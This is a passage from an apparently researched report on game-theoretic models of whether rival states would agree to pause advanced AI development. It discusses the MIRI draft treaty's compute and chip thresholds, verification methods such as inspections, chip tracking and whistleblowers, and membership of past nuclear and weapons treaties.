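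A state whose rival is already racing has much less reason to pause. Pausing would cut its chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%, but the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%. The state would pause only if it considered a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

These break-even points produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues named. The last two columns apply their formulas to equal states and to a pair with a gap of 0.2, in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

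| Outcome | What is stable | Cost of losing control, equal states | Cost of losing control, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Only a race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Either a race or a mutual pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Only a mutual pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

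A large gap makes the leading state more cautious, since it will probably win even if it moves slowly. The trailing state has little chance of winning unless it takes less care over safety, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. An American government that widened its lead over China could therefore make a mutual pause harder to reach, unless both governments already thought losing control of AI would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

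The results also depend on the model's other settings. For equal states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the break-even cost, at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. Cutting the risk from racing from 15% to 5% raises the break-even cost to 2.9. The model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by it, so it cannot represent a state that gains much more speed at little extra risk.

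The pause in this model is also easier to accept than a lasting limit on capability would be. After a mutual pause, one of the states still wins superintelligence safely, and each has a fair chance of being that state. Under a lasting limit, nobody would win. A simpler model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits that case better, because it gives both states zero if neither builds superintelligence. A state that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. Holding back is then better as long as the chance of losing control is more than

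W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

One reader of the post objected that human extinction might not pass that test, because the prize could also be immense. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might believe they would die anyway without it and could perhaps live for centuries with it. In these models, the result depends on how the people in charge weigh extinction against the prize.

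Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Bletchley summit and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and since then the American president has rejected limits. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

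### Why states might race toward a disaster they expect

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues almost the opposite, that once a race is under way, the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however terrible, will not stop it.

Let p be the probability that AGI stays under control, V its value to the state that deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage to each state if control fails. The loser gets nothing. A state that deploys first can expect

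pV − (1 − p)D − I

If it waits, the paper assumes that its rival will deploy instead, so it can expect

−(1 − p)D

The danger appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the state compares them. The state does better to deploy whenever V is greater than I / p. But V must be greater than (I + (1 − p)D) / p for deploying to leave the state better off than if nobody had built AGI. The paper calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where each state rushes to deploy something it expects to do more harm than good.

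Suppose p is 85%, I is 1 and D is 100. A state would then deploy AGI worth more than 1.2, although it could expect to gain only if the AGI were worth more than 18.8. If D were 1,000, the upper figure would rise to about 178 and the lower one would stay at 1.2. A greater danger therefore enlarges the suicide region but does not make states more careful.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thought its own AGI had an 85% chance of staying under control and its rival's had an 80% chance, then with D at 100 it would gain 5 just by deploying before its rival. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. A frightening accident could strengthen this incentive by raising every government's estimate of D.

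Most of the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues comes from what a state expects its rival to do if it waits. In the suicide region the rival is certain to deploy, whereas Roussel and colleagues also allow for a rival that pauses. Mutual racing is also stable in a trust game, so the suicide region can be read as describing two states already stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, which doesn't prove that the better one is unavailable. The suicide region paper notes that it models a race already in progress, while Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins.

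The models also differ on whether one state's restraint makes the world safer while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues assume it does, because the careful state might still win, so the risk falls from 15% to 12.3% in the earlier example. In the suicide region, waiting does not change the risk. The assumption of no change is probably closer to the truth for a state that is far behind, but it is too pessimistic for the leader, whose decision to slow down could delay the most dangerous systems by months.

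The size of the loser's share also matters. If the loser were sure of half the value of AGI, neither state would have a reason to deploy first. In the example with D at 100, a guaranteed share of about 48% would be enough to align the states' decisions with their joint interest. But a winner strong enough to dominate everyone could refuse to hand over the loser's share, which is the commitment problem again.

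The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a short version of the argument, which claims that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear each other more. Neither government has said anything like that in public. American officials deny that the danger justifies a pause, and if they mean this, they are racing because they think the risk is low. Better evidence of danger could then change their minds, as Roussel and colleagues hope. If they privately expect disaster, more evidence would not help, and only a credible promise from China to stop would make a difference.

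Sabotage further complicates the choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time.

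### From two states to many

More competitors would probably make restraint harder. Suppose that every state in a race eventually builds superintelligence and that each has an independent 15% chance of losing control of it. With two states, the chance that at least one loses control is 28%, and it falls to 15% if one state drops out. With nine states, it falls only from 77% to 73% if one drops out. A state that holds back alone therefore gains much less safety when it has many rivals, even though it gives up just as much.

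*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a model of companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Governments differ from firms, above all because they can make treaties, but they also have to decide how much to put into safety while others hurry.

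Experiments with AI players have not settled the question. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a simplified AI race in groups of up to five. Adding players had no consistent effect across models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are poor evidence of how governments would behave.

An agreement among many states also has to fit all their limits at once. A common limit L can exist only if the highest minimum acceptable capability is no greater than the lowest retaliation threshold:

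highest minimum ≤ L ≤ lowest threshold

If the two are equal, the limit would sit exactly where one state starts to retaliate, so negotiators would want some margin. Adding a state to the agreement can narrow the range but never widen it.

The following example is invented. Six states, A to F, have limits on a scale of capability from 0 to 100.

| State | Minimum acceptable capability | Retaliation threshold |
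|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 |
| B | 65 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 75 |
| D | 50 | 85 |
| E | 45 | 60 |
| F | 30 | 65 |

No limit works for all six states, because A insists on at least 70 and E would retaliate at 60. Each state could still agree on a limit with at least some of the others. C and D, for example, could accept any limit from 50 to 75. The pairs that cannot agree on any limit are A and E, A and F, and B and E.

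Persuading A alone would not be enough. Even if A accepted a limit of 40, B would still insist on 65, which is above E's threshold. Persuading E alone would also fail. Even if E tolerated 90, F's threshold would still be 65, which is below A's minimum. An agreement would be possible if A lowered its minimum to 65 and E raised its threshold to 65, but the limit would then have to be exactly 65, with no margin. Mediators who focused on the most stubborn state could therefore win a large concession and still have no agreement.

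If E and F are left out, the remaining states could agree on a limit between 70 and 75, with A setting the bottom of the range and C the top. But even a limit of 70 would let A exceed what either E or F tolerates, and both could still retaliate. The smaller agreement is safe only if E and F lack the means to do serious harm or if someone reassures them separately. Leaving out A and B instead would give a range from 50 to 60, but if those two were the leading AI powers, the agreement would not restrict the states that mattered most.

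States could also hide a workable range by exaggerating when they bargain. Suppose A, B, C and D each overstated their minimum by 3 points and understated their threshold by 3 points. A would then claim to need 73, and C would threaten to retaliate at 72. The four would conclude that no agreement was possible, although any limit from 70 to 75 would have suited them all.

### Separate limits for each state

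In the example, giving each state its own limit instead of a common one would not help by itself, because A would still need 70 and E would still retaliate against any rival that reached 60. Every state in the table tolerates at least as much capability in others as it needs for itself. When that is true, separate limits help only where a state tolerates more from an ally than from a rival.

Suppose E and F were allies of A and would tolerate 75 from it. A could then have a limit of 70, but no limit would work for B, which needs 65 when E tolerates only 60 from it. If E also agreed to tolerate at least 65 from B, B could have a limit of 65 and the other four could have 55. These limits would meet all six states' needs and tolerances, though B's would be the highest F would accept from it. With nine states, there are 72 tolerances to check, because each state may tolerate a different level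 from each of the other eight. Britain, for instance, would presumably tolerate far more from the United States than from Russia.

Separate limits can also help when a state demands more for itself than it will tolerate in others. Suppose one state needs at least 70 for itself and will tolerate at most 60 in its only rival, while the rival needs 50 and will tolerate 80. No common limit would work, but a limit of 70 for the first state and 55 for the second would satisfy both. The United States may be in the first state's position, since it wants to stay ahead of China. But China would have to accept permanent inferiority, and a government that says it needs only 50 may raise its minimum when it sees that its rival has 70.

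### The chance that all nine consent

Even if a suitable limit exists, every state has to agree to it. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of agreeing and decides independently of the others.

| Number of states | Chance that all consent |
|---|---|
| Two | 81% |
| Five | 59% |
| Nine | 39% |

A 50% chance that all nine states agree would require each to be about 93% likely to consent. A 90% chance would require almost 99%. Nothing in the public record suggests that any of the nine is close to that likely to consent.

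Real governments would respond to the same events and to one another, so their decisions would not be independent. If each of the nine still had a 90% chance of consenting overall, the chance of unanimity could range from 10%, if no two states ever refused together, to 90%, if all nine always accepted or refused together.

A serious AI accident, for example, could make every government more likely to consent. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 50%, and each state would be 99% likely to consent if it happened and 81% likely if it didn't. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all nine consent rises from 39% to 53%. The chance that three or more refuse also rises, from about 5% to 12%. This correlation helps a treaty that needs every signature and can hurt one that could survive two refusals but not three.

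Between rivals, a change that makes one state more likely to consent can make another less likely to. China might sign only if the United States lifted its controls on chips, but the treaty might then lose its support in the Senate. India might object to a concession that persuaded Pakistan to join. Negotiators could therefore improve the terms for each reluctant state in turn and never get them all to agree at once.

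Governments may also copy one another. If the United States and China had both signed, a middle power would have less to fear from restraint and more to lose by staying out. If China refused, Russia would have little reason to accept. The 39% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small doubts add up and should not be read as a forecast.

### Politics, mistakes and moving limits

All these models treat a state as one person who calculates well. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians, parties and companies within a country are playing strategic games of their own. An American president who wants to win the next election may value a quick success over a safer country in ten years. A change of government can also change a state's limits suddenly. If state A's minimum rose from 70 to 80 after an election, the agreement among A, B, C and D would lose its only workable range.

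People don't always respond to danger as the models assume, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the winner's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

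Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent did, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The risk fell only on the player who took it, unlike a loss of control over superintelligence, and ordinary people playing for small stakes may not behave like governments with advisers. But the result weakens the hope that leaders will slow down simply because they come to see the danger as greater, since their rival's last move may matter more to them.

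Governments can also misjudge each other's limits. The range from 70 to 75 is narrow, and nobody knows how to measure the scale in reality. If negotiators chose 73 and C's true threshold turned out to be 72, the agreement would provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

The limits each state would accept will change as AI improves. A country whose hospitals, factories and armed forces come to depend on AI will probably insist on keeping more of it. Its tolerance of a rival's AI might rise after years of living alongside a capable system without harm, or fall sharply after one demonstration that AI could track submarines. If A's minimum rose by two points a year and nothing else changed, the range from 70 to 75 would close in two and a half years. Because a treaty can take years to enter into force, a limit that suited every state when negotiations ended might no longer suit all of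 them by the time it took effect.

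## Writing a limit that rivals can check

Negotiators would have to define a limit on AI capability in terms of something inspectors can test or count. They could limit what a model does in tests, the compute used to train it, the number of AI chips a state runs, or the research its scientists do.

### What to limit

A limit on tested capabilities would most directly address what governments fear. A treaty could forbid AI that can locate submarines or design a virus, and allow everything else. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit of this kind, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A test after training may come too late, because by then the state has the model and can copy it. Tests are also unreliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluating models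 as in its early stages. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the state used.

Training compute is easier to limit because developers can estimate it before they start, and a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The main objection is that better algorithms would make the cap less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵, or 20 times what DeepSeek-R1 took. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would hardly matter.

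A limit on chip stocks would cover every use of the chips, including running many copies of a finished model, and chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But the same chips run ordinary services, so a low limit would do a lot of harm to hospitals and businesses. It would also only slow a state down, since the state could train a model for longer on fewer chips.

Limits on research address better algorithms directly, but research is the hardest of the four to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every group of chips that small. The MIRI draft therefore combines limits on compute, chips and research.

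### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

| What a state or company wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further | Forbidden |
| Train with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Train with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together or linked | Only in a declared and monitored site |
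| Move AI chips | Needs approval and 14 days' notice |

Anyone who wants to train a model in the monitored range must first submit the code, data and estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body can pause training if the model shows worrying abilities, and it can grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

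Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the chip threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed, the owner of a legal, undeclared cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days and break the limit on further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues say the chip threshold may have to be lowered, perhaps to eight chips, which would double that time.

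Other researchers would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the four proposals that specify a ban. One sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the MIRI figure. The highest figure would be easier for the United States, China and France to accept and for inspectors to check, but it would also allow far more capable models.

### The rules on research

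The draft restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body decides which projects states must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody may fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal. This boundary would cause disputes, because a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one.

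Each state would need an agency to explain the rules to its researchers and punish violations. The United States and China would also interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

Small experiments would still escape notice, but Scher points out that many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scale. A secret team would eventually need to run an experiment big enough to detect. Most researchers also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by at most about 10% a year instead of two-thirds, so a compute cap would stay useful for much longer.

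That estimate is speculative, and AI may make it wrong. If AI systems do most AI research, a secret project needs few people, and its owner can copy the systems at will. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists.

### Equal limits or tiers

An agreement could set one limit for every state or a higher limit for the leading powers. Separate limits can sometimes satisfy states that no common limit would suit, but they are harder to check. Under a common limit, inspectors don't need to know who ordered a training run to tell that it is forbidden. If the United States and China could train models with up to 10²⁶ FLOP and everyone else with up to 10²⁴, inspectors would have to find out who ordered each large run, since a French company can rent chips in Texas. An American company could also send a finished model to an ally in a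 single file transfer.

Tiers can cause resentment too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States more battleship tonnage than Japan, and Japan left the arrangement in the 1930s.

The MIRI draft applies the same thresholds to every party but gives the parties unequal power. American and Chinese inspectors approve everyone's monitored training runs, and the technical body must share all its information with those two governments but has no such obligation to the others. Russia or India might object more to this inequality than to the thresholds.

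### Declaring chips and finding hidden ones

As the first step in verification, each state would have 120 days from the agreement taking effect to move its covered chips into declared sites and submit a register of their location, type, number and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

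Checking that a register is complete is much harder than checking what is on it. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest. That would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

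Satellites can spot a large data center by its cooling equipment. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts is roughly the power 10,000 H100s need. Intelligence agencies may do better. The table shows what a hidden site would look like and how quickly it could break a limit. The times are based on the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips.

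| Size in H100-equivalents | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building its size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal, though perhaps not impossible | 3 hours | 4 months |

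A site too small for satellites to identify could therefore break the MIRI limit in less than two weeks. To break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in a reasonable time, a state would have to hide close to 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. A state that worries about cheating thus has a reason to prefer a higher limit, even if it also worries about losing control of AI.

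### Inspecting data centers

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, while most other methods need years of research first. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but invasive. It covers American export controls, under which inspectors already check where chips have gone.

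A company might fool inspectors with fake machines. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking identities beforehand and making sure the machines work, but a government could stage a more convincing deception. Inspection by video would be cheaper, but AI can now generate a false video feed.

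Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

A state that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would probably treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but would still not know what was inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested one.

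### Devices that report how chips are used

Devices could show what chips are doing without a foreign inspector reading the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. Three use devices, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress.

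| Device | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Two to five years for a version that could resist a capable state; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network tap | Equipment vetted by both sides copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | One related design might take less than two years to develop and test, and could then go onto existing chips |
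| Power meters and similar sensors | Readings show roughly how much computing a site has done | Needs new sensors and a separate computer that both sides trust |
| Limits on outside connections | Slow links between groups of chips leave enough capacity for answering users but too little for large-scale training | Needs only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Location checks | Servers in known places time how long a chip takes to reply, which limits how far away it can be | About a year, though a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location |

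States could combine some of these in what researchers call compute accounting. The operator declares every job and how many chip-hours it took. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on a trusted computer to check the declarations, then add up the hours. If the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

With a low limit, that remainder has to be tiny. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 11,700 days at the speed used above. Colossus 2, the largest data center, can do about 44 million H100-days of work in a month, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.97% of that work to rule out a single forbidden run. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, accounting for about 74% would be enough.

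All these methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than at detecting how an existing model is being used. Inspectors might confirm that a site was only answering requests and still miss that the requests were for prohibited AI research. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want an agreement before AI becomes good at such research.

### Intelligence gathering and whistleblowers

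Intelligence agencies can start looking for hidden projects without anyone's permission. Under the draft, states would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, and not to deliberately hide anything from them. The United States and China would each use their own agencies to verify compliance independently. Pakistan and North Korea would be much less able to check on either country.

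Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites cannot detect, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up now. The draft would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay informants. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government might object that such a scheme pays its citizens to betray it.

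The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, somebody would almost certainly report it within a year. With 20, the chance would be only 18%. A government could choose 20 loyal people and have AI do most of the work. Informants would also have far more to fear in North Korea than in Britain.

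### Why openness can be dangerous

A state that intends to keep an agreement may still refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors would see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must provide enough transparency to reveal cheating without making the inspected state much easier to attack, and sometimes no level of transparency does both.

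In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. If the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, and if future payoffs count the same as present ones, the deal can hold only when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, which a cheat would lose. G is the gain from a successful programme, and k is its cost. If λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1, the deal holds only if τ is at least 17%. If spies and satellites provide only a 10% chance of detection, the two sides need inspections. These must meet the second condition, that the watching state doesn't learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack.

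Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several periods. In the years before the 2003 war, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and that states expecting deception may then risk an agreement with intensive verification.

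The threat of sabotage would make this problem unusually direct for an AI agreement, because a register of every large group of chips would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that states could more easily disable chips in a few known places, but a government that feared an attack would see that as a reason not to sign.

### Military computers and Israel's nuclear secrecy

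The chip threshold would cover military sites as well as commercial ones. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters that states must declare, and several nuclear-armed states use supercomputers to simulate their warheads. An inspector who saw the programs running there might learn how the weapons work. Even records of power use could reveal when a laboratory was busy.

The draft allows sensitive sites to have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. That would protect secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat would do it where inspectors saw least. The devices that could resolve this conflict aren't ready. Until they are, a state could let inspectors measure the electricity entering a military site and check that it was too little for a large training run. This would work for a small site, but not for one with a large supercomputer, which uses enough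 power to train a forbidden model.

Israel would have a further difficulty because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. If it uses a large computer for nuclear work, the register would reveal the computer's location to the United States and China, and inspectors might infer its purpose from the staff or the programs. Asking to exempt that one site would draw attention to it. Israel would probably accept American inspectors more readily than Chinese ones, but China would have little reason to trust American assurances about a close partner.

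One solution would be to let every state name a few sensitive sites without giving a reason. Military, intelligence and nuclear sites would then look alike on the register, and Israel would not have to confirm whether any of its sites were nuclear. The agreement would need to limit the computing capacity of these sites. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, while one with 100 would need about four months, which would give inspectors or informants more time to notice. But a limit of 100 might be too low for the work that Israel, or any other nuclear-armed state, wanted to protect.

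### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Even good monitoring may become inadequate if states keep adding chips during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two states, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their AI while their compute doubles every six months. If the trailing state secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes. If it waited until month 24, it would have more chips and could catch up in 5.7 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to detect the violation and respond.

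The pause lasts only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both states to pay for. In Gan's example, a state receives 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If the rival has w months to respond, and monitors would on average detect a secret project m times a month, cheating doesn't pay as long as

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

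Each state gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will accept a monitoring cost of at most 1.5. Under Gan's cost assumption, that limits m to 0.056, and the rival then needs at least 6.9 months to respond. After month 18.9, it has less time than that.

| Case | Last month in which both states would support the pause |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
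| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its work | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The trailing state has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. With cheaper monitoring, the model no longer applies after month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Cooperation does not necessarily break down at that point.

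When rivals have similar amounts of compute, there is less warning before the trailing state catches up. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either state would pay for in the base case. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between them could at least begin.

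The figures are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence from real governments and assumed that the trailing state would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. When Gan replaces the assumed dangers with the much higher ones from the scenario behind the model, both states support the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond would not be believable.

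In the model, just enough monitoring to deter a rational state from cheating would also fail to detect 68% of attempts in time. Cutting that to 10% on the first day would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either state would pay for. A government that mainly feared a rival getting ahead might accept the 68% miss rate, but one that feared extinction probably would not.

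In the model, the time to respond shrinks because compute grows, so a cap on chip production would slow or stop the decline. The MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to set such a cap.

### What a third state would change

Gan's model has two states, both at or near the frontier. A third would reduce what each could expect to gain from cooperation. Suppose each of the three expected a third of the control over the future after a race, instead of half. In Gan's formulas, a joint pause would then be worth 1.9 to each state and a race 0.6, while a successful breakout would still be worth 3.2. A state would need 14.4 months to respond to cheating, more than the 12 it has at the start, so the pause would fail immediately. If the three pooled their monitoring and each paid half as much, 7.2 months would be enough and the pause could last about 17 months. This is a rough extension of a model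 built for two states, but it suggests that sharing the cost of monitoring would matter a great deal.

The threat to restart would also deter cheating less. With these numbers, a state that caught a cheat would get 0.6 whether it resumed its own work or kept waiting. If a race among three were more dangerous than a race between two, the state would do better to wait, and a potential cheat would know that. If two honest states both restarted, they would also be racing each other, although neither had broken the agreement.

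Each of the three states might leave the expensive monitoring to the other two. A state that discovered cheating might also hesitate to share evidence that would expose its spies. Suppose Russia had reached the frontier and American intelligence found a secret Russian project. The United States would have to convince China quickly without revealing its source, and China might suspect that the accusation was an excuse for the United States to restart.

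The agreement would also have to account for whichever state could break out fastest. A third state with many chips and its own research methods could catch up with the leader sooner than one that depended on copying it, even if both began six months behind. Inspectors would then have to monitor all three states closely enough to detect a breakout by the fastest, or monitor that state more strictly than the others, which it might refuse.

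## Learning from nuclear treaties that some nuclear powers refused

Nuclear-armed states have negotiated limits on dangerous weapons many times, but almost every treaty lacks at least one of them as a member. The treaties they signed and refused are better evidence of what they might accept on AI than most of their speeches. Some of these treaties achieved a good deal without full membership, while one that eight of the nine states joined failed to stop its largest violation.

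### Which states joined which treaties

The table covers six treaties. Each year is when a state ratified the treaty or joined it by another equally binding procedure. "Signed only" means the state signed the treaty but never ratified it. Most of the years come from the Dutch Treaty Database's entries for the six treaties, including the one on outer space, *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*.

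| State | Outer Space (1967) | Biological Weapons (1972) | Chemical Weapons (1993) | Partial Test Ban (1963) | Non-Proliferation (1968) | Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1967 | 1975 | 1997 | 1963 | 1970 | Signed only |
| Russia | 1967 | 1975 | 1997 | 1963 | 1970 | 2000, revoked 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 1967 | 1975 | 1996 | 1963 | 1968 | 1998 |
| France | 1970 | 1984 | 1995 | No | 1992 | 1998 |
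| China | 1983 | 1984 | 1997 | Refused in 1963, later record unclear | 1992 | Signed only |
| India | 1982 | 1974 | 1996 | 1963 | No | No |
| Pakistan | 1968 | 1974 | 1997 | 1988 | No | No |
| Israel | 1977 | No | Signed only | 1964 | No | Signed only |
| North Korea | 2009 | 1987 | No | No | 1985, left 2003 | No |

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain has joined all six treaties and stayed in them. Israel and North Korea belong to two each. Treaties that take away more of what these states rely on for security tend to have fewer of them as members. All nine belong to the Outer Space Treaty, which did not require any of them to dismantle a weapon. Only Britain and France have ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban without later revoking their ratification. That treaty would stop them from testing new warheads.

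The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main exception to this pattern. Its members must destroy their stocks and admit inspectors, yet seven of the nine nuclear-armed states joined. India, Russia and the United States all declared stocks, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and all three later reported destroying them. They could give up these weapons because they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects AI to become its main source of military and economic strength would find it much harder to give up.

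### What made the Outer Space Treaty easy to join

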